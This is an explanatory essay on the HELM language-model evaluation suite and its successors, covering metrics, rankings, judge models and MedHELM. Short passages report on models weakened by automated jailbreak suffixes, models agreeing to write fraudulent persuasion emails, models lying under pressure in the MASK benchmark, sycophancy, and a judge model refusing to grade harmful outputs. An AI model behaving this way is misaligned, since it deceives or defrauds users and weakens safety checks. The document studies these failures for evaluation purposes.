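HELM compares the groups' accuracies directly rather than combining them into one fairness score, because the right way to combine them depends on the use. Even if a model were equally accurate on all of HELM's groups, the bank still wouldn't know whether its own customers get equal help. Recent immigrants, for example, may lack a document the assistant asks for, and the assistant may handle that badly even if it understands their messages well.

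### Bias

In HELM, fairness is about whether a model's answers are equally accurate for different groups. Bias is about the words the model writes, whether or not its answers are right. The software counts words that it associates with each group and compares their shares with an equal split:

Bias = ½ × Σ |share of group i − 1/k|

Here k is the number of groups. Liang and colleagues give an example with four short model outputs. Three are about mathematicians, with "his" and "he" in one, "his" in another and "her" in the third. The fourth says that a father, son and daughter played soccer. That makes five male words and two female ones, so the shares are 5/7 and 2/7:

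½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214

The highest possible score for two groups is 0.5. To measure stereotypes, HELM counts male and female words only in the outputs that contain a given word. The outputs with "mathematician" have three male words and one female word, so the score for that profession is 0.25. HELM then averages these scores over a list of professions.

The formula doesn't show which gender appears more often, so five female words and two male ones would also give 0.214. It also penalizes a model for the subject it writes about. An accurate summary of an article about a bishop and his brother might contain only male words and get the worst possible score. Liang and colleagues warn that such counts can be brittle, partly because people mark gender unevenly. A writer may specify "male nurse" but write only "nurse" for a woman because readers will assume the nurse is female.

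The word lists, which come from earlier research, also have flaws. The female list contains "femen" where one would expect "females". The list of professions includes "actress", "policeman" and "housewife", which already imply a gender, so an uneven count of male and female words around them is weak evidence of stereotyping.

For race, HELM counts White, Hispanic and Asian surnames, but it has no list for Black people. The White list includes Jackson and Williams, which many Black Americans share, and Scott and Martin, which are also first names. The Asian list includes "hong", so a mention of Hong Kong could count as a mention of an Asian person.

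A bank's assistant mostly writes "you" and "your card", so it would produce few of the words on any list. The bank could not learn from a near-zero score whether its assistant asks Mr. Khan for more proof than Mr. Wilson when both dispute the same payment.

### Toxicity

To measure toxicity, HELM sends each output to the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment roughly as one rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. HELM counts an output as toxic if the estimate is 0.5 or higher, and the score is the share of toxic outputs.

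In the HELM paper's example, Perspective labels one of three outputs toxic, so the toxicity rate is one in three. That output completes a sentence about the father of the American politician Caspar Weinberger with the words "son of an immigrant grocer". Most readers would find that harmless, so the example also shows how the classifier can mislabel text.

The same words can be abusive or friendly depending on who uses them, and annotators from different backgrounds disagree about what is toxic, but Perspective ignores this context. Liang and colleagues knew about these criticisms but still preferred Perspective to newer classifiers that did better in tests, because other researchers had studied its weaknesses for years.

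Jigsaw could also retrain the classifier at any time, which is a less visible problem. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known collection of prompts that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

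HELM scored each model once, around the time it joined the leaderboard, so different models were scored with different versions of Perspective. When the saved outputs of all 37 models then in HELM were rescored with the April 2023 version, the toxicity rates of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic), though its rate fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' scores were so close together that a small change could move one past a dozen others, which is a good reason to distrust the ranking even if the classifier doesn't change.

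Pozzobon and colleagues recommend always rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones. They suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect changes in the classifier. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users switch to another service. After that, nobody will be able to add a model to HELM's toxicity results using the original classifier. Researchers can rescore HELM's published outputs with another classifier or a model judge, but the new scores will measure something slightly different.

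A low average also doesn't rule out rare failures. If one output in a thousand is toxic, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding none, but an assistant that sends 10,000 messages a day would send about ten toxic ones. The bank also would not know how the assistant responds when a customer insults it first, and a polite message with false information about overdraft fees would count as safe.

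### Efficiency

HELM replaces the measured response time, which depends on how busy the provider is, with two estimates. The denoised time is an estimate for the provider's own hardware and software, while the idealized time assumes every model runs on Nvidia A100 chips with Megatron software.

HELM calculates both from the length of the prompt and the length of the answer:

Time = F(prompt tokens) + g × output tokens

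F is the time the model needs to process a prompt of a given length, and g is the time it takes to write each output token. If a 700-token prompt takes 0.3 seconds and each output token takes 0.05 seconds, a 20-token reply takes 1.3 seconds and a 100-token reply takes 5.3 seconds. A model that is fast per token can therefore still be slow to reply if its output is long, which matters especially for newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

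HELM can estimate the denoised time for every model, but the idealized time only for models whose architecture is public. The denoised time is closer to what a customer would experience when few others are using the service. The idealized time is better for deciding whether a more accurate model is inherently slower or just runs on worse hardware.

Liang and colleagues also report the energy used and carbon emitted in training where they have enough information. They multiply the number of chips by the power each draws and the training time, then add 10% for cooling and other overheads. For BLOOM, 384 chips at 0.4 kilowatts for 117 days come to about 474 megawatt-hours, including overheads. Multiplying this by the carbon intensity of French electricity gives about 30 tonnes of CO₂. Meta's OPT-175B used less energy, about 346 megawatt-hours, but its estimate is 127 tonnes because its electricity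 was more carbon-intensive. These estimates are rough and leave out chip manufacturing.

The bank's customers would also wait for the assistant's searches, lookups and filters, and the assistant may call the model several times. HELM's times don't include those steps, so the bank could not learn from them how long it takes to get a blocked card working again.

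## What the comparison of 30 models found

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate of the 30 models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2022, winning over 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on the core scenarios. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, came second, and Anthropic-LM, with only 52 billion, came third. Both text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, but TNLG v2 had not. The team concluded that instruction tuning was an efficient way to improve accuracy. Size still mattered, since all ten models that won more than 55% of their comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters.

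All 30 models are now obsolete, but their results still help show how much a tester who already knows a model's accuracy can learn from six more metrics.

### Accuracy, robustness and fairness

On every scenario where the team measured all three, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise in perfect step, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.) Liang and colleagues thought this was partly a result of how they had defined the metrics. Robustness and fairness are both worst-case accuracies, so when answers are simply right or wrong:

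Robustness = accuracy − D

A model's robustness score is its accuracy minus D, the share of items it gets right as written but wrong in an altered version. Fairness is calculated the same way with different alterations. If models differ much more in accuracy than in D, accuracy and robustness must be highly correlated. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across models, D has one of 3 points, and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 15/√(15² + 3²), or about 0.98.

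The new information is therefore in D, the size of the drop. On the question-answering scenarios it was usually 5 to 10 points, but there were exceptions. TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, and it fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under the robustness perturbations. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Liang and colleagues write that none of the most accurate models had an especially large drop in question answering except on HellaSwag, which is hard to square with that figure.)

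Some drops changed the order of the models. On HellaSwag, a Cohere model with 52 billion parameters scored 81.1%, slightly above TNLG v2, but after the fairness perturbations it scored 66% and TNLG v2 scored 67.8%. On RAFT, the collection that includes Banking77, text-davinci-002 fell from 66.7% to 40.0% under the fairness perturbations, while no other model lost much. Even before the perturbations, text-davinci-002, the overall winner, was mediocre on RAFT, well behind GLM, a model from Tsinghua University that scored 85.8%. Both results would matter to a bank whose customers write in several dialects.

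Typos and dialect words were also fairly easy tests. GLM's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell by only 1.7 points when the software altered them. On the contrast set, where small edits reverse the reviewer's verdict, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 86.9%.

### Where other metrics disagreed with accuracy

The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied, even between similar tasks. OpenBookQA and HellaSwag both test common sense, but more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (with a correlation above 0.8) and worse calibrated on HellaSwag (with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error).

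At least part of text-davinci-002's large calibration error on HellaSwag came from underconfidence. The model was right 81.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.286, or 28.6 points. Even if it had been 100% confident in every answer, it would have overstated its accuracy by only 18.5 points, so at least 10 points of the error came from probabilities that were too low. An underconfident assistant would pass too many chats to the bank's staff, which costs money but is safer than passing on too few.

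The team also found what it called a surprising trade-off between fairness and gender bias. Models with better fairness scores tended to use male and female words less evenly, with an average correlation above 0.5. However, the fairness score mostly tracks accuracy, so this may largely mean that more accurate models had more uneven word counts. Word counts also depend on the subject of the text, so this could happen without any prejudice in the model. Liang and colleagues suggested that better measures would separate the bias in a source text from the bias a model adds to it.

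The BBQ benchmark contains questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous cases, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks the person who fits a stereotype shows a bias. The three most accurate models on BBQ were text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%), and they were the only ones whose bias in ambiguous cases matched common social stereotypes. The other models' bias went against those stereotypes. But none of them reached 40% accuracy, and guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%, so many of them may have been too weak at the task for their answers to show much about their biases.

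Copying also increased with accuracy. Most models reproduced no long passages from books, but the ones that copied most were among the most accurate. Anthropic-LM and OpenAI's davinci, for instance, could continue the opening pages of several Harry Potter books.

### Gaps between groups

HELM uses bits per byte to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. This is the average number of bits a computer would need to store each byte (about one character in English) after using the model's predictions to compress the text, so lower is better. Meta's OPT-175B did best on the tweets in TwitterAAE, but it scored 1.506 for White English and 2.114 for African American English. These scores mean it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 35% in White English and 23% in African American English. Every model did worse on African American English.

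This gap in text prediction may not produce an equal gap in how useful a chatbot's answers are. Across models, bits per byte on another large collection of text was a poor predictor of accuracy on the core scenarios.

CivilComments, where the model judges whether a comment is toxic, is closer to a real use. Anthropic-LM was right on 62.8% of comments that mention Christians and 54.7% of those that mention Muslims. OPT had similar accuracy on comments about Black and White people (51.3% and 50.8%), but its robustness, the share of comments it got right in both original and altered form, was 8.8% for comments about Black people and 24.3% for those about White people. A model that guessed separately on each version would get both right about 25% of the time, so OPT's 8.8% suggests that small changes to the text systematically flipped its answers on comments about Black people. Accuracy alone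 would not have shown this, though a model that does no better than chance is unfit to moderate comments about any group.

### Toxicity depended on the prompt

In most ordinary scenarios, the models almost never wrote anything that the classifier counted as toxic. They did so much more often when the prompt was toxic.

| Input | Share of toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Search questions and question-and-answer dialogues (NaturalQuestions, QuAC) | Under 1% for every model |
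| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 2–3% for several models |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles (BOLD) | 1% or more for only one model |
| Non-toxic web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 3.4% at most |
| Toxic web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 10% or more for nine models, up to 15.7% |

YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, had the highest figure, and its rate on non-toxic prompts was 2.8%. A tester who ran only the tests in the first row would conclude that toxicity was a solved problem, but the results in the last row contradict that. HELM's emphasis on realistic contexts gives more weight to the first row, though a bank with angry customers also needs the results in the last row.

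### Do many benchmarks measure many abilities?

If a few underlying abilities determined the results on all of HELM's scenarios, many of the scenarios would be redundant. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using HELM's data on 29 models and 27 tasks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting text).

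The analysis grouped BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with mathematics problems under reasoning. This suggests that the two tests partly measure how well a model can work out an answer. But text-davinci-002 was far ahead of nearly every other model on all three, so one or two strong models may have produced much of the pattern. The statistical fit was also poorer than social scientists normally accept, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models.

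Studies with more models often find a single dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the top factor accounted for almost 70%, although that analysis allowed for two smaller factors.

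The research group Epoch AI has turned this idea into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

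The first factor's apparent dominance depends on which tests are included. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it explained 90% of the variation on five popular benchmarks, yet scores on the programming test HumanEval were almost unrelated to scores on a harder version of MMLU (a correlation of 0.04). In *CogBattery* (2026), the first component explained only 39% of the variation on psychological tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits language understanding into several skills, including understanding long documents.

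It also depends on which models go in. Suppose that the scores on two benchmarks are each the sum of a model's general capability and an unrelated part specific to the test. If the general part has variance V and each specific part has variance S, the correlation between the two benchmarks is:

r = V / (V + S)

In a sample that runs from tiny old models to the best new ones, V might be 9 and S might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models of similar strength, V might be only 0.25 with S still at 1, and the correlation between the same tests falls to 0.2. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warned that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations.

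*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this problem in a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. About half of the variation between models on that factor was associated with their release dates. After adjustment for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no true drop.

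Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' small advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. So one number summarizes a leaderboard well, but roughly a fifth of the variation on the work benchmarks remained unexplained either way. That fifth could matter a great deal to a bank, which usually chooses among models released at about the same time.

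The reason the general factor exists is also disputed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a model that improves will improve at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same table of scores.

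Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the gains did not seem to carry over fully to mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, a high index is weaker evidence that a model can handle a bank's own procedures, which no developer had a reason to train for.

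### Do safety metrics add anything?

These factor analyses mostly use accuracy and similar scores, so they are better evidence on whether testers need many tasks than on whether they need many metrics. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the metrics more directly in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and put them on the same scale. They then combined them into one capability score per model, using the weights that made the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

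| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear cases | Finds the answer that the text supports | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
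| BBQ, ambiguous cases | Avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

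AdvGLUE is the closest of these to HELM's robustness metric. The original versions of its tests had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so adding typos and paraphrases did not make the scores any more independent of capability. The two halves of BBQ, however, gave opposite results, which fits HELM's finding that accuracy on BBQ and freedom from stereotypes do not always go together.

For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probabilities, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure close to the one in HELM had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If c is a model's stated confidence and a is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then for right-or-wrong outcomes:

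Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first looks better calibrated because lower scores are better.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and in such a mixed group almost any two skills will rise together. Two measures with a strong negative correlation are also related, not independent. Capability predicted sycophancy fairly well, but the most capable model was not the least sycophantic.

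More recent tests have found that models with similar accuracy can differ in other ways. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a difficult test of factual knowledge on which Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly. On the questions they did not get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 64% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time. They therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered just 16% of questions correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers, about 22%. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

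The relationship between safety and capability may also be changing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and results on a test of misaligned behavior (acting against the developer's or user's intentions) was −0.45 for the original 21 models and 0.07 for 19 models added in July 2026. The samples are too small to show that the relationship weakened. But three models with nearly equal capability scores had very different safety scores: 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3.

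## Combining many scores, and the suites that followed HELM

Choosing between two models is easy when they are equally capable and one is safer, but harder when each is better on a different measure. Suppose model X labels 90% of a bank's test queries correctly but only 60% once the software has altered them, while model Y scores 80% and 75%. A matrix like HELM's contains all four numbers, but the bank still has to decide which model is better.

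To do that, it has to decide how much each number matters. If accuracy gets a weight of w and robustness gets the remaining 1 − w, X comes out ahead when:

90w + 60(1 − w) > 80w + 75(1 − w)

This is true when w is above 0.6. A bank whose own staff type the queries might reasonably choose 0.8, and one whose customers write on their phones might choose 0.5. The two banks would then buy different models on the same evidence. Liang and colleagues did not believe that one set of weights would suit everyone.

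The bank doesn't need to weight the metrics if one model is at least as good as the other on all of them, but this becomes rarer with each added metric. If seven metrics were unrelated, a given model would beat another on all seven in one comparison out of 128.

### Mean win rate

Even a ranking by accuracy alone has to combine sixteen scenarios, and their scores are not in the same units. A score on Banking77 is a share of correct labels, while a score for summaries depends on how many word pairs match a reference. HELM's designers got around this with the mean win rate. On each scenario, the software calculates what share of the other models a model beats, and it then averages these shares:

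Mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

Here S is the number of scenarios and M the number of models. Stanford CRFM argues that this measure is meaningful even when scenarios use different scales, but concedes that interpreting a win rate requires knowing which other models were compared.

Adding other models to the comparison can even change which model ranks first. Suppose only models A and B are compared, and A does better on two of three scenarios. A then leads with a mean win rate of 2/3 to B's 1/3. Now add models C and D, and suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D on scenarios 1 and 3 and B, C, D, A on scenario 2. A's mean win rate is still 2/3, but B's rises to 7/9, so B leads even though no score for A or B has changed.

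| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 6/9 |
| B | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| D | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 1/9 |

B is now ahead, although neither model's answers have changed. If C and D were weaker versions of B, B's developer could move B ahead of A just by submitting them.

Voting theorists call this method the Borda count. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any method that uses only rankings and respects unanimous verdicts must either share the Borda count's weakness or let one voter (here, one scenario) decide everything.

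Win rates also ignore margins. A lead of 0.1 points on a scenario counts as much as a lead of 30 points.

### Mean scores

A plain average of the scores avoids both problems, since a model's average doesn't depend on the other models and larger leads count for more. But it mixes different units, and tests where the models' scores are far apart have more influence than tests where they are close together.

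The choice between mean score and mean win rate changes the ranking in HELM Long Context, a September 2025 leaderboard for tasks with very long inputs. Stanford CRFM ranked its 11 models by mean score, which put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini second and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fifth. Ranking by mean win rate instead, using the same published scores and counting ties as half a win, makes the two models swap places. Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tests, but on two of those its lead was less than 0.01, and each test had only 100 questions, so the mean score seems fairer in this case.

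A test whose scores vary little has little effect on an average, even when the metric is the reason they vary so little. Scores for summarizing a novel ran only from 0.11 to 0.18, because high scores are rare on that metric, while scores for questions that require combining several documents ran from 0.35 to 0.70. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on summarization but came eighth overall. A tester could rescale every test's scores to the same spread before averaging, but that spread depends on which models take part, so a model's average would again depend on which other models were tested.

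A plain average is also a weighted index, with equal weight on every test, so an average over HELM's core scenarios would mostly reflect question answering.

A bank that knows what it can't accept may do better with the whole matrix of scores. For example, it could discard every model that misses more than 5% of fraud reports and choose the cheapest of the rest. This takes more work than reading a leaderboard, and the bank has to defend the 5% limit, but it doesn't have to decide how to weigh missed fraud reports against performance on film reviews.

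### What the later suites kept and dropped

Stanford's researchers used the HELM software to build a series of smaller leaderboards.

| Suite | Published | Tests | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | November 2022 | 16 core scenarios | Mean win rate |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | Questions, mathematics, law, medicine, translation | Mean win rate |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Five safety benchmarks | Mean score |
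| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | Knowledge, reasoning, instructions, dialogue, mathematics | Mean score |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | Five tasks with very long inputs | Mean score |
| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | Seven Arabic-language benchmarks | Mean score |

HELM Safety ranked models by mean score in 2024, and the main leaderboard later did the same with HELM Capabilities. Stanford CRFM gave two reasons for moving away from win rates: they depend on which models are compared, and small differences in scores can reverse a ranking.

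Most of the seven metrics had gone by then. HELM Lite covered only capabilities and ran each test once instead of three times. Besides calibration, it dropped the altered test items, because robustness and fairness had correlated well with accuracy. Much of that correlation came from the way HELM defined the two metrics, so dropping the items saved money but also removed the chance to catch exceptions, such as text-davinci-002's unusually large fairness drop on RAFT.

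HELM Lite's software marked right answers wrong when they were wrapped in extra words, as those from newer chat models tended to be. GPT-4 Turbo finished behind the older GPT-4 for this reason. Stanford CRFM argues that the penalty is fair when another program has to read the output, though the format doesn't matter when a person reads it. A wordy label could break the bank's software, but a wordy reply to a customer would not.

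Each of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities has a single score for accuracy or quality, so accuracy, broadly defined, is the only one of the original seven metrics that still affects the main ranking. The top three models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.679), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.674) and DeepSeek v3 (0.665). Gemini led mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Claude was best on knowledge and reasoning, and DeepSeek was best on dialogue, the closest of the five scenarios to a bank's needs.

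Tests of bias and harmful output moved to *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated 24 models on discrimination, fraud, harassment and other risks. One of its five benchmarks, BBQ, supplies the questions on discrimination. The other four mostly test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. HELM's toxicity metric, by contrast, was designed to count rude language.

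Kaiyom and colleagues also tested a form of attack that the original HELM had left out. They used harmful requests from HarmBench to which an automated method had added text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Scores for nine models fell by 26% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.633 to 0.281. Even without an attack, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money. The researchers warn that their results can't establish that a model is safe, and that even the best-scoring models are very likely to behave unsafely at times.

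Other suites extended HELM to images and audio. The software's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists versions for models that generate images from text (HEIM), interpret images (VHELM) or process audio. The software can still measure efficiency, bias and toxicity, although the main ranking no longer uses them.

*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) describes a leaderboard made with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model, LLM-X, came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the team published every prompt and response, so outsiders can check the scoring. The leaderboard also excluded models whose reasoning mode can't be switched off, so it can't show that LLM-X is better than those. In June 2026 the team disclosed that, on parts of two benchmarks, a bug had left out the passages the questions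 were about. Fixing this changed some scores only slightly, so those questions may not have depended much on reading the passages.

### Model judges

Several of these suites use model judges, language models that grade another model's output. The tester gives the judge a question, an answer and usually a list of criteria or a reference answer, and the judge returns a score. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, judges came into use as test questions became more open-ended. For example, a question about a disputed payment could have many good answers, and a program that counts words matching a reference answer would give most of them low scores.

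*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), an early use of model judges at Stanford, rated answers to users' instructions on several dimensions and compared the judges with human raters. It used absolute ratings, which mark each answer separately, rather than preferences between two answers, so a tester can tell when both are bad.

*Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023) cites preliminary studies in which judges were inconsistent and easy to influence. A judge may also prefer an answer because it is long, comes first or resembles the judge's own writing.

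Kaiyom and colleagues found that a cautious judge may refuse to grade some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the answers from DBRX, a model that had done badly on HarmBench, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Dropping the missing grades makes the weaker model look safer than it is, because a judge is most likely to refuse the most harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of the 24 models by mean score, so the best model on a safety test can be a poor choice to grade it.

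Some judges also gave their marks in a format the software couldn't read, and HELM Capabilities then often counted the answer as wrong. The original instructions for grading Omni-MATH led judges to make things up about long wrong answers, and Stanford CRFM replaced the instructions after people checked a sample.

HELM Capabilities averages the marks of three judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to reduce bias and to have a fallback when one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's random error has a standard deviation of s and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error of:

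s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

Averaging three judges' scores cuts the error by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. If all three judges prefer long answers, averaging doesn't reduce that preference at all. Models from the judges' own families were also on the leaderboard, so the judges could have favored them. Any such favoritism didn't decide first place on dialogue, because DeepSeek v3 won and no DeepSeek model was a judge.

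### MedHELM

MedHELM applies HELM's approach to medicine, a field the original left out. By the time researchers built it, leading models were answering about 99% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that such an evaluation "doesn't tell us anything about what matters". That is too strong, since failing the exam would be a bad sign, but little of a doctor's work resembles a multiple-choice test.

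Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, began with a list of tasks from a published review. Working with a clinician, they sorted 98 of them into 21 subcategories and five categories, including writing clinical notes, communicating with patients and administration. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category, rated the list's coverage at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The revised list had 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

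The survey is good evidence that the categories make sense to clinicians, but weaker evidence on how much each task should count, because it did not measure how often each task comes up or how much harm a mistake would do.

The team assembled 37 benchmarks to cover the list. Thirteen were new, and 12 of those used real patient records. (The paper's counts of 13 benchmarks with free-text answers and 22 with fixed ones add up to only 35.) Fourteen of the 37 are private, partly so that developers can't train on them. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, and most of the 121 tasks have none of their own. Decision support counts more than twice as much as administration in the overall ranking because it has 12 benchmarks and administration has five.

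For questions with fixed answers, the software checks whether the model's answer matches. For free text, three model judges rate accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale, and the software averages their ratings. Bedi and colleagues call this a jury and compared it with 20 clinicians who rated 56 of the same outputs. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance.

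| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians | 0.47 |
| BERTScore (automatic text similarity) and clinicians | 0.44 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) and clinicians | 0.36 |

The team concluded that the jury had matched human evaluators. But with only 56 outputs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the test can't distinguish the jury from BERTScore, which is much cheaper. The jury's marks are also averages of three ratings, so they contain less noise than one clinician's opinion. The clinicians agreed only moderately with one another, so even a jury that matched them perfectly would reproduce an uncertain standard.

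Changing the judges on the jury made little difference. Different juries agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of 13 datasets. This shows that the judges rate models similarly, but they could still all miss the same error, such as a wrong dose in a fluent note.

MedHELM still ranks models by win rate. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first among nine models with 66%, although o3-mini had the higher average score (0.77 against 0.75). Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. Testing one model cost between $805 and $1,850, including the jury.

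The results by category are more useful to a hospital than the ranking. Scores were highest for communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest for administration (0.53 to 0.63). The models had particular trouble calculating medical values, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. The scoring may explain some of this gap, since a jury gives partial credit for a decent note while a billing code is either right or wrong. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little administrative data in training.

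MedHELM also found that some models ranked lower in medicine than on general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th, and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th. The paper concludes that general benchmarks can't reliably predict performance on medical tasks. These drops are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. MedHELM ranked only nine models, so the 44th percentile is sixth place and the 56th is fifth. If the general leaderboards include many weaker models, a model could lose dozens of percentile points in MedHELM without doing any worse against the same eight rivals.

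Although MedHELM's tasks are closer to clinical work than exam questions are, it is still a static test. The paper criticizes HealthBench, another medical benchmark, for leaving out the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant, but MedHELM's own items also consist of one context, one instruction and one scored response. The paper does not systematically measure calibration. It leaves to later work whether a model defers to a doctor when it is unsure, whether searching for documents helps and how well doctors work with a model's help. A hospital could use the results to decide which model to try for drafting notes, but it would still have to find out whether its doctors notice the errors in those drafts.

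### Maintenance mode

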